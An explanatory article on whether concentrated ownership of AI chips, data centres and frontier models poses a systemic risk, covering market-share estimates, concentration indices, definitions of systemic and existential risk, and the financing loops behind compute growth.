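# Concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure as a systemic risk

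## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. A few companies own most of this equipment. The largest data centre owners, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Several of them train AI models and also rent computing capacity to other firms that do the same. At some of the companies that own the chips or train the models, one or a few founders hold enough votes to decide what the company does.

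Critics hold that this arrangement endangers society as a whole. Banks, hospitals, schools, governments and armies are coming to rely on AI, they say, and AI relies on equipment that few people control, so a technical failure or a bad decision at one owner can harm many people at once. They add that ownership brings money and leverage, which the owners can use to sway the governments that ought to restrain them. And if AI systems become able to do most of the work for which rulers have always needed other people, a small group might, in their view, use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

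In the United States, politicians from both major parties have voiced this worry. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, on a concentration of "capital, information, and political power" that he considers unprecedented in American experience, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, who complains that the big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". People who share the worry can mean quite different things by it, and neither senator mentions permanent rule in these remarks.

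### Dominance, influence and lasting control

The claim has three parts. The market claim is that a few firms hold most of the market for what AI needs. The influence claim is that the owners of those firms have undue power over governments. The lasting-control claim is that a small group could gain power over everyone else that nobody could later take away. Chip counts and sales figures help assess the market claim, and records of lobbying, donations and government decisions help assess the influence claim. No group has ever held lasting control of this kind, so the case for the third claim has to rely on history and on reasoning about what future AI could do.

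In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) writes that one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access when it likes, while users cannot take their accumulated history to a rival. She concludes that a world dominated by such models is authoritarian in structure whatever its owners intend, and that the grandchildren of today's users will live in it. The premise describes a market that customers find hard to leave, and it takes a good deal of argument to get from there to a conclusion about political rule over generations. The premise also oversimplifies, because the firm that trains the model often does not own the machines. Stanger herself mentions a laboratory that has committed $250 billion to purchases from a single cloud provider.

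Market dominance has in several cases failed to bring political power, or brought it only for a time. China's technology companies dominated their markets until the state turned on them. Fortune (2022) wrote that the entrepreneur Jack Ma went from being the most powerful capitalist in China to being effectively invisible. Governments in the United States, a democracy, have also acted against tycoons. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* notes that the banker John Pierpont Morgan personally did the job of a central bank in the panic of 1907, and that Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to avoid a repetition. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies. A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but the company avoided it on appeal.

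The same article compares the leaders of AI with the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of technology in America. It scores them on their companies' revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth and their control over the company. Henry Ford ranks first, while Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google all rank in the bottom half. This is some comfort, but less than it seems, because the ranking dates from April 2026 and these men may be years from the height of their power. Employment is also a poor measure of power for a company whose product does the work of employees.

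Critics have a better precedent in the British East India Company, a private corporation that governed much of India. According to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), it minted coin, levied taxes, ran courts and kept an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. A firm can therefore become a government, but the company's rule was not permanent. It lasted more than a century before the Crown took over. During that rule, the company raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, in which at least a million people died. Power can do terrible harm without being permanent, so someone who rejects the lasting-control claim may still have strong reasons to fear the owners' influence.

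A critic who argues from the market claim to the influence claim must show how ownership changes government decisions and why the usual checks fail to prevent this. A critic who argues from influence to lasting control must also explain why courts, elections, rival firms, rival states and the owners' deaths would all fail to end that control. The danger that a small group might rule through AI could also exist without a dominant private owner. If a government seized every data centre in its territory, no private owner would dominate the market, but the danger could be greater than before.

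### Compute and the layers above it

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) notes that the word can mean a number of calculations, the chips that perform them, or the whole stack of chips, software, servers, cabling and cooling that lets thousands of chips work together. Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers such as 3.7 or 0.002, and rate hardware by how many it completes per second.

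In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it cheaply, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. But chips are physical objects, and their owner can shut others out. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability and say governments could use it to enforce rules on AI. Private owners can use it too, which is why critics care who owns compute. The paper also lists centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

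Production begins with chip designers, above all Nvidia, and chip manufacturers, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Data-centre owners buy the finished chips and supply the electricity, cooling and networks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest installations hold more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. A cloud service rents out machines over the internet and charges customers for what they use. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, on machines they own or rent. Other firms build products on these models. A hospital's note-taking software might use one company's model, running in a second company's data centre on chips designed by a third and manufactured by a fourth.

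A model needs compute for training and again every time someone uses it, so a developer that rents its machines depends on the provider for as long as it has customers. Even an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has to run on somebody's hardware. Vipra and Myers West found that start-ups entering the field had to get compute credits or make another deal with a large technology company, or build on a hosted model from a firm with such a partnership. Google claimed in 2023 that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, a figure that Vipra and Myers West advise readers to treat with skepticism.

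Hyperscalers also depend on suppliers. Microsoft has listed chip availability as a risk factor in its annual reporting, and in 2023 it was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. Counting only data-centre owners would miss this dependence, because the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain may be a chip designer or a factory.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Financial regulators use the term "systemic risk" for failures that spread, though they have no single agreed definition. The Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024) notes this lack of agreement and cites the European Central Bank's definition, which is the risk that financial instability becomes so widespread that it impairs the financial system and endangers growth and welfare. The EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board (EUR-Lex) similarly refers to a disruption in the financial system that could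 seriously damage the real economy. Failures can spread when one bank cannot repay another, or when many banks hold the same bad asset.

Systemic risk in the financial sense is the risk that one failure or abuse spreads through a whole system because its parts depend on each other or on the same thing. This meaning also applies fairly well to computing. If banks, hospitals and schools all use one cloud provider, a single outage can stop them all. The example comes from *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. The danger here comes mostly from dependence on a common supplier.

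The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the models. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model as examples.

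The legal test therefore depends on what a model can do, not on ownership. A company that owned every data centre in Europe but trained no advanced model would fall outside the definition, and a ten-person firm could fall inside it if its model were as capable as the best. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice applies only to providers of models that carry systemic risk. An ordinary power cut at a cloud provider would hardly count as a risk specific to a model's capabilities, even if it closed many hospitals.

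Writers on AI safety often use "systemic risk" more loosely, for harm that comes from how society is organised around AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply it to threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social systems. Their examples include power concentration, mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge and cascading infrastructure failures, the last of which overlaps with the financial meaning. The looser meaning is a bad fit for the critics' concern that an owner could deliberately use AI to seize power, because Grey and Segerie class intentional harm as misuse.

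The market claim needs the financial meaning of systemic risk. Unless failures spread, it is only a complaint about prices and competition, which may be justified but is not a danger to society. The influence claim uses the loose meaning, since owners can gain too much influence even when the infrastructure works perfectly. The lasting-control claim also uses the loose meaning if control accumulates gradually, but becomes a claim about misuse if someone takes control deliberately. None of the three uses the legal definition, and a critic who cites the AI Act as official recognition that concentrated ownership is a systemic risk has misread the Act.

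### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie, citing the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential outcome, along with extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems. They distinguish these from catastrophic risks, which harm about a tenth of the world's population or more but from which humanity could recover.

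Permanence separates the two categories. A dictatorship that oppressed billions of people for fifty years and then fell would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one under this definition. The lasting-control claim is therefore the only one of the three that describes an existential outcome in itself, and only if "lasting" means permanent. The definition also puts rule by a few owners in the same category as loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. People may therefore dispute which of the two deserves more attention.

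### From unequal access to corporate power

The concern began among researchers who could not get enough chips. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) coined the term "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and non-elite universities. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences to study what changed after 2012, when a program trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. Few people had expected the boom, so Ahmed and Wahed could treat it as a natural experiment. They used conferences outside AI, which the boom had barely touched, to estimate how participation in AI conferences would have developed without it.

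The technology firms among the world's 500 largest companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than that estimate, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated, but the evidence that compute was the reason is weaker. It comes from an analysis of the papers' wording, which showed the large firms working more on deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that the firms also had more data and were hiring scientists away from universities. They worried about biased systems and narrower research, and did not discuss political rule. They pointed to a publicly funded research cloud as a remedy.

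The AI Now Institute treated unequal access as a question of power. In an April 2023 report, it argued that there is "no AI without Big Tech" and attributed the companies' dominance to three advantages: they held the most data about people's behaviour, they owned the computing infrastructure, and governments treated them as national assets because of rivalry with China. It described start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The institute also warned that companies on which so many others depend become single points of failure, which is what systemic risk means in finance.

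*Artificial Power* restated the case in harsher terms in June 2025. It found that the main players had hardly changed in two years, and that the newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic were backed by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It now accused "tech oligarchs" of using AI to justify rebuilding the state and the economy to suit themselves. Later models have overtaken its claim that AI often fails at basic tasks, though the AI Now Institute said that its argument held whether or not the technology worked well. The report also described the industry as a bubble and its power as "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critics' case, in which nobody can ever remove the owners' control. *Artificial Power* therefore lends much more support to the market and influence claims than to the claim of lasting control.

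## Who owns the chips, data centres and models

The market claim holds better for some parts of the supply chain than for others. One or two firms dominate most steps in making AI chips. The finished chips have more owners, although five companies hold most of them. Two of the best-known AI developers own almost none of the machines they use.

### Making the chips

Manufacturers print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy from it.

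Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to analysts' estimates collected by the research organisation Epoch AI. Those estimates may include an older generation of chips that the leading AI designs no longer use, so Epoch AI runs its own model with shares of 85, 90 and 95 percent. TSMC also dominates packaging, the later step in which processors and stacks of fast memory are mounted on a common base to make a high-end AI chip. Almost all of these packages go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, so a competitor that learned to make equally good processors would still need somewhere to package them.

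The memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These firms don't consistently report sales of it separately, so their market shares are uncertain. Micron sold nearly $2 billion worth in the quarter ending in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates total sales at $7.9 billion for the second calendar quarter of that year and $9.5 billion for the third, which would give Micron between a fifth and a quarter of the market.

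Among chip designers, Nvidia held about 70 percent of the market in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Every major hyperscaler now designs its own chips, but TSMC makes those too, so a company that stops buying from Nvidia still depends on the same factories. Google's TPU chips are the most important alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's figure. (One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) If total chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, TPUs made up roughly 25 percent of the computing power sold that quarter.

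### Owning the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. These figures come from Epoch AI, whose ownership data does not yet cover 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) reported that Google alone held about a quarter of the total.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these shares are estimates from a model. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have sold, and converts each type into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. The seventh generation of Google's TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers, assigning those that Google and Amazon designed for themselves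 to the company that designed them.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because Nvidia rarely discloses who bought what, though it does say that large cloud companies bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combined these disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' reported capital spending, and concluded that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of that revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for 9 each, and Oracle for 7 or 8. These revenue shares slightly understate the companies' shares of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If the largest buyers together buy a share *h* of the chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they buy half the chips at a 10 percent discount, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

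Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives each company's total in H100-equivalents: about 5 million for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The article conflicts with Epoch AI on which chips Amazon uses, but its totals are consistent with Epoch AI's. They add up to about 14.25 million, or 71 percent of the roughly 20 million that the industry had sold by then.

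The next largest owner after the five is CoreWeave, a younger company that does little except rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates its holdings at 852,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had about 550,000 in its two large data centres in Memphis. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent of the world total, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone. That figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Counting them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 percent. The other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own machines, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories.

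The trend in these figures is more reliable than the level. An earlier version from Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The revision changed the start and end of the series by a few percentage points but left the rise about the same size. Individual inputs have changed much more. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent after experts commented on its assumptions. Measuring chips by their peak speed on paper also ignores differences in memory and software that can make one chip far more useful than another for a given job.

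Companies do not always fully own the chips and data centres they control. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without applying strict legal criteria, and warns readers not to treat its figures as financial accounts. Outside investors own part of SpaceX's second Memphis data centre, and lenders may hold a company's machines as collateral. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Network World, hyperscale operators own 60 percent of the data-centre capacity they use and lease the rest. Synergy counts more operators than the five in Epoch AI's figures, and attributes 48 percent of the world's data-centre capacity to them. AI chips are therefore concentrated among fewer companies than data centres in general.

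### Using the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, which train two of the leading families of AI models, rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parent companies' machines, but have to share them with the rest of the business. Showing who can train and run frontier models therefore requires counting chip use separately from ownership, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) did for five American developers in September.

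| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. OpenAI's figure is more reliable because the company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the frontier laboratory. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many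 chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached this conclusion in May and called the underlying estimates tentative. Whether the later table supports it depends on how long new chips take to install. The table's medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still waiting for installation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. The cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own account for business customers, which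 may add as much as 5 percentage points to the developers' share.

A few AI laboratories therefore probably used no more than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, models from smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for biology, robotics and video. But owners can change how their chips are used. Meta began to give its frontier laboratory priority in late 2025, and it could move chips away from advertising without anyone's permission. A developer that rents chips would first have to find a provider willing to supply more.

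In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre, to Anthropic, even though Anthropic's Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December 2025, and says Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole year. The order of the developers in the table may therefore be out of date.

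Market-share data is poorer for models than for chips. Google and Meta build their models into search engines and social networks, so their AI revenue is hard to separate out. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in ability is narrower. On tests of cybersecurity skill in October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. A late entrant can apparently come much closer to the leaders in model quality than in revenue or compute.

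### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities sum up a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring market shares gives extra weight to large firms. A market with ten equal firms has an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly has one of 10,000. The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. They kept these guidelines after the change of administration in 2025.

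Concentration in chip design is far above the threshold. Nvidia's 70 percent share alone contributes 4,900 points to the index. Shares of sales and shares of installed compute differ somewhat, so a lower estimate is also reasonable. If Nvidia had 65 percent and Google 18 percent, the index would still exceed 4,500 (4,225 plus 324) before counting AMD, Amazon or Huawei.

For chip ownership, dividing each hyperscaler's holdings by the world total of 20 million gives Google 25 percent, Microsoft 17.5, Amazon 12.5, Meta 11.25 and Oracle 5. The calculation is then:

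25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,239

CoreWeave and SpaceX add about 26 points to the index. The remaining owners could add at most about 90 if none is larger than CoreWeave, so the index lies between about 1,265 and 1,360.

| Layer | Leading firms | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC (85–95%) | 7,200–9,100 |
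| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3,300 or more |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (about 70%) | above 4,500 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle (71% together) | 1,265–1,360 |

By the authorities' standard, the ownership of AI chips is not highly concentrated, but every layer beneath it is. Critics who direct their complaints at the hyperscalers are targeting the least concentrated layer in the table. A merger could quickly make that layer highly concentrated too. When two firms combine, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, so a merger of Google and Microsoft would add 2 × 25 × 17.5, or 875 points, and take the index past 2,100.

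The ownership figure is also hard to interpret because an HHI is meant to describe a market in which customers choose among sellers, and much of this compute is not for sale. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its figures, and leaving out its chips raises the index to about 1,450. Also leaving out the half of Google's compute that does not go to its cloud business lowers the index to about 1,150. Microsoft and Amazon keep some of their chips for internal use too, but they do not say how many. None of these corrections on its own raises the index to 1,800.

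### What the index leaves out

An HHI treats each firm as an independent competitor. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in all five hyperscalers, and economists disagree about how much such common investors weaken competition. In the extreme case where the five companies behaved as a single firm, their combined 71 percent share would contribute about 5,000 points instead of 1,239. The true figure is presumably much closer to 1,239, because the companies spend heavily to outdo each other.

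Some firms have closer ties. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and rent it machines, and Google also competes with it. Some financiers back several developers at once. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership between Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google produce its TPUs, and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is over ten times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A chart of owners or users would show the two developers as separate competitors, even though they relied on the same backers.

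A list of owners doesn't show how rental contracts split control. Epoch AI credits Colossus 1 to SpaceX, which owns it. Anthropic decides which models run there during the contract, and SpaceX decides whether to renew. Counting the 300,000 H100-equivalents as Anthropic's instead would barely change the HHI, though they make a large difference to what Anthropic can train. The terms of such contracts, including their length and the grounds on which an owner may end them, would be better evidence of the balance of power than ownership shares, but the companies keep most of these terms private.

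The index also measures only one layer at a time. If a hundred companies owned equal shares of the chips, the HHI would be 100, but they would all still depend on TSMC for new chips, and TSMC would depend on ASML for machines. TSMC's power is different from a cloud company's, though, because installed chips would keep running if TSMC stopped deliveries, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer's service immediately.

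### Universities and the checking of company claims

Universities own too little computing power to appear as a category in Epoch AI's ownership data. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers in 2025, up from about 40 percent in 2019, and governments owned most of the rest. Ahmed and Wahed traced the effect of unequal access through conference papers up to 2020. The hardware gap has since become very large. In January 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s, then among the largest at any university. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using about 103,000 H100-equivalents, or 170 times as many. OpenAI's compute then grew roughly 17-fold in two years, so the university would have needed more than 10,000 H100s by the end of 2025 to keep the ratio the same.

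This limits what outsiders can verify. Researchers can test a finished model with little compute by buying access as customers, although the company may change the model or withdraw access. They can also study the internal workings of open-weight models on hardware that many universities can afford. Checking claims about training takes far more compute. If a company reports that a new method makes its largest models safer, or that a model improved because of a better algorithm rather than more compute, a proper check requires training large models with and without the change. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The 600 chips in Texas, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need more than two and a half years to repeat that run. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs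 of that size at once.

Experiments on small models can refute some claims and support others, but they cannot show that a result holds at a scale only the companies can reach. It is hard for outsiders to establish even how much compute a company has. Epoch AI had inferred from one group of Amazon's data centres that about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips existed. In March 2026, Epoch AI switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed, and the estimate fell to about 1.4 million.

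## Why ownership concentrates, and what pushes against it

The five hyperscalers raised their share of the world's AI compute by eight percentage points in less than two years. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) summarizes one explanation, a feedback loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. A company that starts ahead should pull further ahead unless one of these steps fails.

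### The loop, link by link

The money that starts the loop does not have to come from AI. Google and Meta can buy chips with profits from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to find investors and lenders. Companies can no longer buy more compute when lenders lose confidence or sellers have nothing left to sell. In the spring of 2026, supply was the more immediate limit. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely reason.

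More compute produces better models as long as larger training runs and more experiments keep improving them. It does not give a company a lead if rivals can reach the same quality with fewer chips. Compute alone has not been enough for Meta, which owned more at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented but was still trying to catch up in May 2026. Meta is imperfect evidence, though, because roughly half of its chips were used for other work.

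Good models have brought in customers. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). This link weakens when customers decide that a cheaper model is good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, to $17 billion, so competition has slowed the loop here but not stopped it.

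A company can use revenue to buy more compute only if some is left after it has paid to serve its customers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). This spending therefore grew by more than three-quarters in three months while revenue grew by 47 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

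Anthropic has also committed to buy far more than it can pay for out of current revenue. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. According to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the company describes its revenue in its filing as "primarily consumption-based" and warns that long-term contracts do not cover much of it. If customers left, its revenue would fall much faster than the payments it owes.

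Much of the money in the loop also goes to other companies. A developer that rents its machines pays the cloud company that owns them, and the cloud company pays its suppliers. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that most of the extra spending has gone to Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. This is one reason the layers beneath the cloud companies have stayed so concentrated. A developer can therefore win the most customers and still own almost none of the infrastructure it uses.

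### Costs that favour large firms

Economies of scale are savings per unit that come from producing more. Conventional software has enormous economies of scale because an extra copy costs almost nothing. AI has weaker ones, since using a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. If training costs *F* and each request costs *c* to serve, the average cost of *q* requests is:

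average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and serving each request costs one cent. A developer with 100 billion requests has an average cost of three cents per request, while one with a trillion requests has an average cost of 1.2 cents, which is a large advantage. Growing tenfold again would only reduce the average to 1.02 cents. In this example, scale favours a few large developers over many small ones, but gives much less reason to expect a single winner. However, the advantage returns with every new generation of models if each costs more to train than the last.

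The data centres also add fixed costs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Nvidia sells the most expensive part of that capacity, but actual projects do cost tens of billions of dollars. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion.

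Few companies can spend on this scale. Klein calculates that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were investing a combined $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, seven times the rate at the end of 2022. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out smaller cloud companies and what developers build for themselves. Epoch AI's estimate for all AI capital spending in 2026 is also close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

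### Buying ahead of everyone else

Companies that can commit early pay less for compute. About $5 billion, or half, of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for capacity under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A start-up that cannot commit to five years of rent has to pay the higher price or go without. The loop works through contracts as well as technology, because a company with large revenue today can secure lower costs for years.

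The shortages behind these prices are physical. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the supply of the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that shortages persisted in late 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

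Electricity has had a more mixed effect. A site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment is worth far more than an empty field, and the hyperscalers do not own all such sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, that several smaller developers are building for Anthropic. Anthropic gets capacity sooner by using several developers at once than by waiting for one company to develop every site. Scarce power has therefore helped some newcomers become owners, at least of the buildings.

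Large companies also have an advantage in designing their own chips. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million, so it is worthwhile only for a company that will use a great many. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Google can use some of these itself without paying Nvidia's profit margin and supply the rest to others, while a small cloud company has to buy from a designer. But every TPU that replaces an Nvidia chip also weakens Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, so an investment that strengthens a hyperscaler can also make chip design less concentrated.

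### Suppliers that finance their customers

Cloud companies invest in the developers that rent computing capacity from them, as Google and Amazon have done with Anthropic, and some of the money comes back as rent. The investment lets a developer grow faster than its own finances would allow and gives the cloud company a large customer. More recently, suppliers have begun to guarantee their customers' debts.

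In the largest such deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the guaranteed debt but demanded 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Epoch AI points out that this difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last.

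Google has made similar promises for the five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and provide the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in the developer of one of the sites.

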